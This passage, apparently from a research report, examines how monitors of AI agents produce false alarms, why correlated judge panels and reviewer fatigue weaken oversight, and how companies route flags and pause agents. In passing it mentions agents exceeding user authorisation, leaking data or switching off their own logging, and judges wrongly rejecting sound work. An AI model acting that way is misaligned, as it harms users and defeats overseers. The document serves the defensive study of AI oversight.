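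Real models make both kinds of error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common one. The verdict never changed on about a third of the pairs, but it was close to a coin flip on some others. Repeating a comparison helps when the verdict varies, but not when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge that always preferred whichever answer came first would repeat itself perfectly.

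Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly repeated runs of one model share errors. On a scale where 0 means that runs err independently and 1 means that they always agree, one family of models scored 0.94 to 0.97 and another 0.66 to 0.71. They also tested a formula, the beta-binomial, that predicts a panel's majority vote from this correlation. For three runs that must all agree, it becomes:

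chance of a flag = p × (ps + 1) ÷ (s + 1) × (ps + 2) ÷ (s + 2)

Here p is the chance of a flag on one run, and s is (1 ÷ correlation) − 1. The table applies the formula to the ambiguous and harmful sessions above.

| Correlation between runs | Harmless session flagged by all three | Harmful session flagged by all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 93% |
| 0.95 | 28% | 95% |

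When a panel's runs are correlated, requiring them all to agree removes fewer false alarms but also misses fewer real cases. For a rare problem, this makes the unanimous flags much less reliable. If the monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate ran three times independently, about 99% of its unanimous flags would be right. With a correlation of 0.7, only about 1.6% would be right, barely better than the 0.94% from a single run. MagicSchool's experience fits the second case much better, since a 40% cut in flags from three runs implies a correlation of roughly 0.7.

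Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, and found that the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

More capable models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies that were each 91% to 93% accurate at picking the better of two responses. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When a leading model was paired with a smaller open-weight one (a model that anyone can download and run), their errors were much more independent, with a correlation of only 0.07.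 But the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and if all models must agree before a flag is raised, a weak model can block a correct flag.

A team can judge how useful a panel is by running it on a few hundred labelled sessions and counting how often its members make the same mistake, which is close to what Hossain and colleagues recommend. If the shared mistakes have an obvious cause, such as test passwords, correcting the definition of failure will help more than adding votes.

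### How much a miss has to cost

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show that a small reduction in misses can come with a large increase in false alarms. They had five language models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one requirement. When it broke one, the models could always see a customer review that revealed the fault. Some recommendations came with a trace, a written account of the checks the assistant had supposedly made.

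A confident trace made the models flag more recommendations, including more sound ones. When the reviews did not identify the restaurant, a detailed trace cut misses from 1.4% to 0% but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. Across 1,000 recommendations, half of them faulty, that is 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. The trace is therefore worth including only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

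The ratio of fifteen to one applies only when half of all cases are faulty. If 1% are faulty, a miss has to be about 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the trade, and at the 0.01% in the running example, about 150,000 times as bad. A company that loses 100 hours to each miss and ten minutes to each false alarm has a ratio of 600 to one, so it should accept the trade only if more than about 1 session in 41 is harmful.

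Most of the increase in false alarms came from three open-weight models, while two Anthropic models changed much less. One of the open-weight models wrongly rejected 96% of correct recommendations with the most elaborate trace, up from 58%. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described cut false alarms under that trace by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three open-weight models. For a monitor that reads agent logs, the equivalent would be to mark which file, account or agent each piece of evidence concerns.

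Chen and colleagues recommend tracking how often an AI overseer rejects work already known to be good, because a single accuracy score doesn't show whether the model has become worse at spotting errors or more likely to reject work in general. A model that has become worse at spotting errors needs replacing, but one that rejects too much may only need less to read or a different threshold.

### The real problems that a stricter monitor misses

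One objection is that a company can make a monitor raise fewer flags by letting it miss real problems. MagicSchool's severe cases only partly address this, because they were synthetic, and results on real actions are less reassuring.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether the company's AI coding agent may act without asking the user. A fast filter checks each action, and a slower check with written reasoning re-examines whatever the filter flags. The second check cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions, but it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

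The complete system missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. These were a different kind of danger, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a monitor can do well on synthetic cases and considerably worse on real ones. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to, an error that a test set of blatant violations would not reveal.

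However, a true flag that nobody reads fails to prevent harm, just as a miss by the monitor does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands one at a time. One request in each session was clearly dangerous. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Permission requests differ from flags, since most are routine and nothing has marked them as suspicious. But a monitor that misses 17% of real problems can still prevent more harm than one that misses 7% if the second monitor's reviewers have stopped reading its flags.

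MagicSchool limits the loss by keeping the cases on which its panels disagree. If only some runs find a failure, the system records the case but leaves it out of the main queue, which keeps that queue short. Analysts can review these split verdicts when they have time. This is a simple form of the flags graded by confidence that some monitors use.

To save money, MagicSchool's panels stop at the first run that finds no failure, so a case that passes on the first run never produces a split verdict and never reaches the second queue. With three independent runs and a 95% chance of a flag on each, about 86 of every 100 harmful sessions would reach the main queue, 9 would reach the second, and 5 would reach neither. Running the whole panel on a random sample of passed cases would show how many real problems this misses.

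The second queue will also contain far more false alarms. The ambiguous session with a 30% chance of a flag is about ten times as likely to end up there as in the main queue. If nobody has time to read the whole second queue, the team should label a random sample each month and loosen the panel rule for any evaluator whose split verdicts often turn out to be right. Rohlfs and colleagues say their arrangement would not suit front-line moderation, where a delayed flag may be useless.

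### Finding the false alarms already in the queue

Raising the threshold works only if real problems tend to score higher than false alarms. Yan and colleagues found that this is often not true of current agent monitors. When they ranked the 510 alarms from their test sets by score, true and false alarms were mixed throughout, so no cutoff would have separated them.

Researchers developed a way to rank alarms by how likely they are to be false, using positive-unlabelled learning, a family of methods for training a classifier when people have labelled some examples of one class and none of the other. Here the labelled class is safe sessions. Each test used 40 sessions that were known to be safe and that the monitor had not flagged, plus a pool of unchecked alarms.

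The 40 safe sessions are unlike the false alarms the method is meant to find, because the monitor let them through. The method compensates by shifting the safe examples towards the boundary between flagged and unflagged sessions. It also avoids treating every unchecked alarm as unsafe during training. It then combines the rankings from several models and adjusts the result according to how the alarms relate to each other and to the safe examples.

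If a team checked only the 27 of the 510 alarms (5%) ranked most likely to be false, it would find about 23 false ones on average. It would find 18 using a small language model that judged each alarm afresh, 17 using the best of eight existing positive-unlabelled methods, and 12 using the monitors' own scores. In a larger test of 4,054 alarms, the top 5% contained 94 false alarms, compared with 66 for the same positive-unlabelled method.

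The larger test also gives a reason not to close these alarms automatically. The top 5% was about 203 alarms, so more than half of the alarms ranked most likely to be false were real. Yan and colleagues use the ranking only to decide which alarms people check first, and they suppress none. The ranking probably suits people calibrating a monitor, who want to collect false alarms quickly and find out what they have in common, better than it suits the reviewers who depend on the monitor and want to see the real problems first.

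### Why precision drifts

A well-calibrated monitor may become poorly calibrated even if nobody at the company changes it. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, and the share of responses flagged rose from 3% to 89% in a single day. The team had to spend time establishing that only the measurement had changed and the responses were no worse.

Newer models are not reliably better judges. Yang and colleagues compared successive sizes of one model family and successive releases of another on four datasets. Only 2 of the 18 upgrades clearly improved accuracy, both from the smallest model to the next size up. A company should treat a new model version as a new monitor. It can keep the old version running while it tests the new one on its labelled sessions and severe cases, and switch only if the new one does at least as well.

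Precision can also fall because people do their jobs well. Skilled operators prevent many of the events that should trigger a warning, so a larger share of the remaining warnings are false, even though the warning system is as good as before. Meyer and Bitan explained this in *Why better operators receive worse warnings* (2002) and demonstrated it in an experiment on controlling a simulated process.

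Making an agent safer can sharply lower its monitor's precision, the share of flags that are right. Suppose a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.01% and 10 sessions in 100,000 are harmful, which gives it a precision of 49%. Engineers study its flags and fix the agent until only one session in 100,000 is harmful. The monitor's precision then falls to 8.7%. Reviewers who notice only that most flags are now wrong could easily conclude that the monitor has broken, even though its flags helped engineers make the agent safer.

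These causes of drift need different responses, and the team can tell them apart by running the monitor every week on a fixed set of labelled sessions and labelling a sample of its live flags. If the monitor starts to flag more of the harmless sessions in the fixed set, the monitor has changed, and the team should recalibrate it or go back to the old version. If results on the fixed set are steady but live precision has fallen, the live sessions have changed. Harmful sessions may have become rarer, or the agent may have begun a new kind of harmless work that triggers false flags. The team can usually find out which by reading the recent false flags.

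## Presenting flags and routing them to people

Two companies could run the same monitor at the same threshold and get very different results from their reviewers. One might add each flag to a long list as a single line. The other might attach the relevant part of the log, show how likely the flag is to be right, and pause the agent until somebody decides. Presentation can change how long a check takes, what reviewers can check the flag against, and what happens if nobody responds, though it can't make the flags more accurate.

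### Evidence that reviewers can check

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports the most detailed research on this, four experiments with 256 students. The students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm system inspected containers of finished product and showed a red or green light for each one. They had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, while also doing arithmetic to order more chemicals. The system always caught 80% of faulty containers and flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers from 5% to 81%, which gave different groups alarms with a precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Students practised with their alarm and then learned its true record.

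In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. At a precision of 70% or 90%, 16 of 21 students acted on nearly every alarm. At 50% or below, 16 of 35 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on nearly all. When most alarms were false, ignoring them was the best policy, and it left more time for orders.

Manzey and colleagues then let 80 other students check each alarm by opening an image of the heat inside the container, which always showed correctly whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on orders. Checking was the most common response at every precision from 10% to 70%. The researchers had expected people to check most often when precision was 50%, where they were least certain, and to go on ignoring alarms that were nearly always false. But by the second half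 of the experiment, only two of the 32 students in the 10% and 30% groups were ignoring more than half their alarms, and none more than 90%.

Students with the least precise alarms made the best decisions. Those whose alarms had 10% precision were right about 98% of them, while those whose alarms had 70% precision more often acted without checking and were right about only 82%. The comparison with the first experiment isn't perfect, since different students took part and the second group could earn a larger bonus. But the bonus is unlikely to explain such a large change in behaviour.

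Checking alarms left the students less time for their other work. The three groups with the lowest precision completed about 61 orders per block, compared with about 75 when they couldn't check alarms. At 10% precision, the checks were probably not worth the time under the experiment's scoring. Students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so checking an alarm instead of ignoring it gained them 0.4 points on average. In the same eight seconds, they could have earned roughly one point from orders. Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking" and suggest that people may fear a miss more than a false alarm even when both lose the same number of points. A company could benefit from this tendency, because a miss does it far more harm than a false alarm.

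Making checks harder had little effect. In the third experiment, 60 students had to inspect pressure as well as temperature, which raised the time per check to about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often overall, but the pattern was the same, and only three ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

Effort matters for AI flags, which can take 20 minutes to check. The reviewer in the earlier example, who loses two hours to a missed incident, had reason to stop making ten-minute checks after ten false flags in a row. If better presentation cut each check to two minutes, checking would remain worthwhile until the 58th false flag in a row.

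Workload had a clearer effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to open and close valves in the right order to replace coolant. Students whose alarms had a precision of 10% now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. At 30% and 50%, checking remained the most common response. The extra work brought back the cry-wolf effect only for the least precise alarms, but these are the most similar to AI monitoring flags, whose precision may be below 1%. A company may gain little from attaching good evidence to every flag if reviewers have several other jobs to finish that day.

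The heat image was also always conclusive, which few logs are. A log may show that an agent deleted a folder without showing whether the user wanted it deleted. Manzey and colleagues note that they don't know how conclusive evidence has to be to have the effect they found.

### Warnings that state how likely they are to be right

An ordinary flag looks the same whether the suspicion behind it is strong or weak. A graded warning, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, shows the reviewer how strong the suspicion is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the idea in 1988. In their experiment, people did a tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers contained a signal, and a simulated monitor used colours or a synthetic voice to convey how likely a signal was. The graded warnings could improve performance on both tasks, and they didn't necessarily demand more attention.

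Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested how many grades are useful. They gave 44 students a version of the chemical-plant task with no way to check alerts. All three alarm systems raised 68 alerts per 100 containers but divided them differently.

| System | Grade | Precision | Alerts | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
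| Two grades | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Three grades | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two grades than with an ordinary alarm, and fewer still with three. The whole improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they let through did not differ significantly between the systems.

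With three grades, students almost entirely ignored the lowest one. Its 34 alerts included about six of the 29 real faults the system detected. Ignoring these alerts made sense in the experiment, where a miss and an unnecessary repair carried the same penalty, but it would be harmful where misses are worse. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that students may have treated yellow as green. If so, a stricter threshold on an ordinary alarm could have done everything the third grade did.

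Wiczorek and Manzey found a similar shift in a 2014 experiment that Wiczorek and colleagues summarise. People acted on about 70% of ordinary alarms, 43% of which were correct. When alerts came in two grades, people acted on 99% of the higher-grade alarms and 31% of the lower-grade warnings, or 47% of all alerts. Grading therefore made people ignore more alerts, but mostly ones that were likely to be false. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that grades may also protect a system's reputation. If a warning says only that something might be wrong, it isn't clearly mistaken when nothing is wrong, so people may not count it as an error.

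These benefits may be smaller for reviewers who can open a log. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, combined graded alarms with evidence that people could check. When they made the evidence harder to check, graded alarms had no advantage over ordinary ones. This is discouraging for AI monitoring, where checks are slow, although none of these studies used anything like an agent's log.

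Grades could still help a company choose what its reviewers read first. In the earlier threshold example, a strict setting produced 20 flags, and a looser one added 200 more, only one of them correct. If the monitor marks the 20 as likely and the 200 as unlikely, reviewers can start with the 20. They may then never open the 200, even though the one real case among them would justify the time. A manager who wants the lower grade read will probably have to set aside time for it.

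This works only if the monitor's scores separate real problems from false alarms, and Yan and colleagues found that current agent monitors' scores often don't. A likelihood grade also differs from the severity grade that analysts in security centres already rely on. A flag with a 2% chance of preventing a 100-hour loss saves two hours on average, while one with a 50% chance of preventing a half-hour loss saves only 15 minutes. Reviewers need both the likelihood and the severity to see that the first flag matters more.

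AI models can now give reasonable estimates of a problem's severity. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had models read ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood had worsened. The models explained what had gone wrong, quoted evidence from the conversation and scored each problem's severity from 0 to 7. More capable models gave scores closer to those of human experts, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1. Sheahan did not test whether the scores or quotations changed how people responded to flags.

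### How OpenAI routes its flags

OpenAI monitors its own models during development as well as those its customers use. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it monitors models during development. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text). They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and all its actions. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing.

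If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false. In an ordinary queue, the agent carries on if nobody reads the flag, but here the teams are supposed to stop it even if they are unsure or haven't finished checking. The rule should limit the damage from discounting flags, though after many false pages a team might accept weaker proof that the next one is false.

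The arrangement for customers is different and depends on how they use the model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of its GPT-6 Astra model, the monitor can automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In the API, which developers use to connect their own programs to the model, the task simply stops.

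According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, a paused chat has a button for reviewing the monitor's findings, which OpenAI advises users to compare with what they intended the agent to do. Users can let the task continue if they think the agent was right, though the monitor may pause it again. On mobile devices, or for customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, the company sometimes can't give a detailed explanation, and the chat can't resume.

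Developers have to plan for both stops and alerts, which OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* treats separately. The system can stop a conversation only if the developer's program preserves its context in certain ways. Other requests through the same interface can trigger an alert to a server the customer runs, but the agent keeps going. Setting up alerts does not turn on automatic stopping, so a customer who has set up only alerts still needs someone to respond to them.

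The first message in an alert contains only an identification number, which the customer's software uses to retrieve the details. These may include a category of concern, but not a transcript or full report, and sometimes they include no reason for the flag. The customer therefore has to find the session in its own records and work out what happened. OpenAI warns that a flag does not prove the agent disobeyed, and that a harmful action may have finished before the monitor noticed it.

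Coverage is uneven too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring of all external use of Astra with tools, but the developer guide excludes requests made through the Chat Completions interface. A customer who uses that interface would be mistaken to rely on an absence of flags, because this monitor doesn't check those requests.

OpenAI acknowledges false alarms in *Path to Astra*, which warns that the system may occasionally interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But that comparison doesn't show what share of the flags on either model were correct.

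None of these documents reports the monitor's precision or false-alarm rate. They also don't report how often users let paused tasks continue, how often paged teams dismiss a flag, or whether either group responds differently after a run of false flags. OpenAI's arrangements are useful examples of how to route flags, but they don't yet provide evidence of which arrangement keeps people paying attention.

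### Warning a person or stopping the agent

An automatic stop has the obvious advantage that nobody can ignore it. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong stop costs. If a warning would go unread, stopping the agent pays when

precision × loss prevented > (1 − precision) × cost of a wrong stop

Suppose the monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate stops every session it flags, and each correct stop prevents a 100-hour loss. Its 9.5 correct stops would save 950 hours, but its 1,000 mistaken stops would interrupt harmless work.

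| Cost of one wrong stop | Total cost of wrong stops | Precision needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 0.2% |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 1% |
| 10 hours | 10,000 hours | 9.1% |

Stopping when even this poor monitor raises a flag is worthwhile if the user can resume the task after a glance at the findings, but not if a wrong stop destroys a day's work. The ability to resume can therefore matter as much as a large improvement in precision, but OpenAI offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation through the API. If half the harm is usually done before the stop, the saving falls to 475 hours.

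Manzey and colleagues recommend automating the response when people can't check an alarm and its precision can exceed 50%, since people act on nearly all such alarms anyway. When precision is lower and a miss would be disastrous, they recommend requiring people to respond every time, as airline pilots must for collision warnings. They inferred this advice from how often students responded, and did not test an automatic stop against a human decision. The closest test for AI is Anthropic's comparison of its classifier with paid testers, but it used permission requests instead of flags.

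A pause that lasts until somebody decides combines the two approaches. It also changes who suffers when a flag goes unread. An unread warning mainly harms the people whose data the agent might leak, and they don't know the flag exists. If the agent is paused, an unread flag holds up the person waiting for its work, who will soon complain. Those complaints should keep reviewers from forgetting flags, but they also give reviewers a reason to press "continue" without reading the findings.

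For the same reason, a company should think carefully about who decides whether a flagged agent can resume. The user who gave the agent its instructions can often tell at once whether an action was intended, much as an air traffic controller already knows the traffic. But that user also wants the task finished. A company could let users resume after minor flags and require a second person for flags on actions that could harm somebody else. This compromise seems sensible but is untested.

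### One queue or several

Distrust of one monitor can spread to others, which is a good reason to give each monitor its own queue. In the earlier example, monitor A raised 500 flags with a precision of 1%, and monitor B raised 20 with a precision of 50%. A reviewer with time for only 20 flags would find ten real cases in B's queue. If the monitors shared a queue, 20 flags drawn at random would contain, on average, fewer than one real case.

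Long lists also cause trouble in control rooms. Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cite an argument that displays showing alarms one after another can mask some of them. They also note that when an alarm keeps switching on and off, operators tend to acknowledge it before working out where it came from.

But separate queues could make it easier for reviewers to abandon a monitor altogether. They might treat A's queue as students treated yellow warnings, and A's flags contain five of the 15 real cases. Separate queues also hide when two monitors have flagged the same session, which can be strong evidence of harm if their errors are independent. A reasonable display would group flags by session, show which monitors raised them and let reviewers sort by monitor. The experiments on spreading distrust support keeping the monitors' records distinct, but they did not compare one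 queue with several. Different labels on a shared screen may not be enough to stop distrust of one monitor from spreading to another, since people grouped drones together even when the drones looked different.

### What to show with each flag

A reviewer who sees only a verdict must either trust the monitor or search the whole log. Quoting the suspicious lines should make checking much faster. The students studied by Manzey and colleagues saw independent evidence that was always correct, so the results may not apply to quotations the monitor chooses itself. A monitor that misinterprets a session will tend to quote the lines that led to the error. Flags should therefore link to the full log and show the user's instructions beside the quoted action, because many disputes will be about what the user allowed. Chen and colleagues found that a confident written account could make AI overseers reject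 sound work, and such accounts may influence people in a similar way.

It is harder to decide whether to show reviewers each monitor's record. Reviewers who know the record from the start won't overreact to an early run of false flags, but if they see that a monitor has low precision, they might not check even its first flag. Manzey and colleagues told every student the true precision, so their study can't show whether hiding it would have helped. Their results do suggest that telling people about a poor record need not stop them from checking. Students who knew that 90% of their alarms were false still checked most of them when a check was quick and they weren't too busy.

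Hiding a monitor's name would prevent reviewers from dismissing a flag because of its source, but they would then have no way to give monitor B's flags more credit than monitor A's. It is probably better to show a separate record for each kind of flag, so that false password flags don't count against warnings of data leaks. The display could also state the average time saved by checking a flag, which would give reviewers a reason to open it. "About one in 106 of these flags is right" sounds like a reason to close the flag, even though each check of that monitor's flags saves about 56 minutes of work on average.

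## Finding out whether reviewers have stopped heeding a monitor

Like a doctor's high override rate, a high dismissal rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers have stopped heeding a monitor. If 10 of a monitor's 1,000 flags are right, a careful reviewer who reads them all and a careless one who escalates 10 at random will both dismiss 99%.

### What the queue's records can show

The dismissal rate becomes useful when a company compares it with each monitor's precision. If reviewers confirm a smaller share of a monitor's flags than are right, they must be dismissing some real cases:

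share of real cases dismissed ≥ 1 − (share of flags confirmed ÷ precision)

If half of a monitor's flags are right and reviewers confirm only 20% of all flags, they are dismissing at least 60% of the correct ones. Comparing these rates doesn't distinguish the careful reviewers above from the careless ones, because both confirm exactly 1%.

A company has to measure the monitor's precision by auditing a random sample of flags, including dismissed ones. If it relies on its reviewers' own decisions instead, it will record every wrongly dismissed flag as a false alarm, and the monitor will look less precise as reviewers read less.

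The time spent on each flag is also informative. A reviewer who closes a flag about a forty-step session after four seconds hasn't read the log. But a gradual fall in the average time is weak evidence, because people get faster with practice. In a four-month study described in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), 22 airport screeners inspected images for up to an hour at a time. They sped up during a session whatever their workload, but they detected fewer threats only when handling many images per minute.

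It also helps to record whether the reviewer opened the log. A reviewer who opens most logs from one monitor and almost none from another is clearly treating them differently, though this may be a sensible use of limited time. Reviewers can also open a log without reading it, and could do this with every log if managers start counting clicks.

A blind second review checks whether reviewers decided correctly. Another person judges a random sample of dismissed flags, mixed with some confirmed ones, without knowing the original decisions or which monitor raised each flag. Without blinding, hindsight can distort the result. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, note that estimates of the share of cancers doctors missed on earlier scans range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person checking knows about the later diagnosis.

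The second reviewer should ideally come from outside the team, because colleagues who have seen the same false alarms may make the same mistakes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites laboratory work in which a second searcher tended to miss the same rare targets as the first.

A second review takes a lot of reading when the monitor has low precision. Suppose reviewers dismiss 995 of the 1,000 flags, including five of the ten real cases. A random sample of 100 dismissed flags has about a 59% chance of containing none of those five. The company would have to review about 450 dismissed flags to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take 75 hours at ten minutes each.

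### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

A company can avoid most of that reading by placing seeded cases, whose answers it already knows, among the real flags. The share of seeded problems that reviewers catch is an estimate of the share of real problems they would catch.

Over nine months, Evans and colleagues slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists in a hospital's breast-screening service. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, they missed 12%.

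Each radiologist saw only about eight of the inserted cases, so the 30% describes the whole practice and not any one person. Companies will often have the same problem of small numbers. If reviewers catch all 30 seeded cases, the true catch rate could still be as low as about 90%, because reviewers with a true rate of 90.5% have a 5% chance of catching all 30. After n catches out of n, the lower limit at 95% confidence is:

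lowest plausible catch rate = 0.05^(1/n)

Reviewers must catch 59 in a row to show that their catch rate is at least 95%, and 299 in a row to show that it is at least 99%. If they catch 27 of 30, the true rate could be as low as 76%.

### Lost ability or greater reluctance

A poor catch rate may mean that reviewers can no longer tell real flags from false ones, or that they still can but want stronger evidence before they call a flag real. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, calls this ability sensitivity. It calls the amount of evidence a person demands the criterion, which works much like a monitor's threshold.

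Let H be the share of real flags that a reviewer calls real, and F the share of false flags that the reviewer calls real. The usual measures are:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(20%) is −0.84. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer is only guessing. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards calling flags false, and a negative c towards calling them real.

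The table shows four imaginary reviewers who each judged 50 real flags and 50 false ones.

| Reviewer | Real flags called real | False flags called real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 10 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Ben | 32 | 2 | 2.11 | 0.70 |
| Carla | 32 | 26 | 0.31 | −0.20 |
| Dev | 18 | 4 | 1.05 | 0.88 |

For Ana, H is 90% and F is 20%, so d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, and c is −½ × (1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. Ben and Carla both caught 32 real flags. Ben distinguishes real flags from false ones as well as Ana does but demands more evidence, whereas Carla is barely better than chance. Training in how to read logs might help Carla, but Ben already knows how to read them.

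Dev closed 60% of his flags unread and judged the rest as Ana would have, confirming 18 of 20 real ones and 4 of 20 false ones. His d′ across all his flags is half of Ana's, although he reads logs just as well. A company should therefore calculate these measures only from flags whose logs the reviewer opened, and report the share left unopened separately. Otherwise it may mistake a reviewer's distrust of the monitor for a lack of skill and send them for training.

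Reluctance isn't always a mistake. Under the same theory, the best criterion depends on how rare real cases are and what each error costs:

best c = ln[((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × (cost of a wrong confirmation ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

If a miss wastes 100 hours and a wrong confirmation wastes one, the best c at 1% precision is about 0, so Ben is too reluctant to confirm warnings. At 0.1% precision, the best c is about 1.1, and Ben's c is closer to that than Ana's.

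The formulas fail if a reviewer catches every real flag or rejects every false one, because z is then infinite. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases of that kind. With 50 cases, the replacement rates are 1% and 99%.

A subtler problem is that d′ assumes the evidence varies as much among real flags as among false ones. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that this assumption doesn't suit baggage screening. When they told 31 airport screeners to be readier to call a bag suspicious, d′ fell, although the instruction should have changed only the criterion. They recommend also calculating:

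dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with a threat. They estimate this ratio at about 0.5. With that value, Ana scores 2.15 and Ben 1.56, so Ben may have lost some ability after all. The right value for agent logs is unknown, so a company shouldn't conclude much from a small difference in d′.

### Why people miss rare problems

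Reviewers can become reluctant without distrusting anything. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, even though no monitor had misled them. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, researchers have since found the same pattern with baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.

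Caruso and colleagues combined results from 29 publications that compared rare targets with ones present about half the time. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was higher by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data.

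The mammogram results fit this pattern only partly. The formulas give a c of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic for the averages that Evans and colleagues report, but d′ also falls, from 1.79 to 1.37. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study.

People also seem more likely to miss the types of target that appear least often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A team that often sees leaked passwords could still overlook an agent that switches off its own logging, so a company needs seeded cases of each serious kind.

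Feedback can make people more reluctant to report a target. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted their criterion more when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Telling reviewers the outcome of every flag would correct a mistaken opinion of a good monitor, but if almost all the flags are false, it could also make them more reluctant to call any flag real.

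The rare-target effect has exceptions. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people look for tools among other objects. People who couldn't correct their responses missed 10% of tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when only 2% did. People who could correct their previous response missed 4% and 10%, respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant. They had often noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key.

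An undo button for recently closed flags would be an easy way to use this finding, but it may not help much. Chen and Howe note that a chance to correct mistakes doesn't remove the effect in more difficult searches, and reading a log is surely harder than spotting a hammer. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

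### Projected threats at airports

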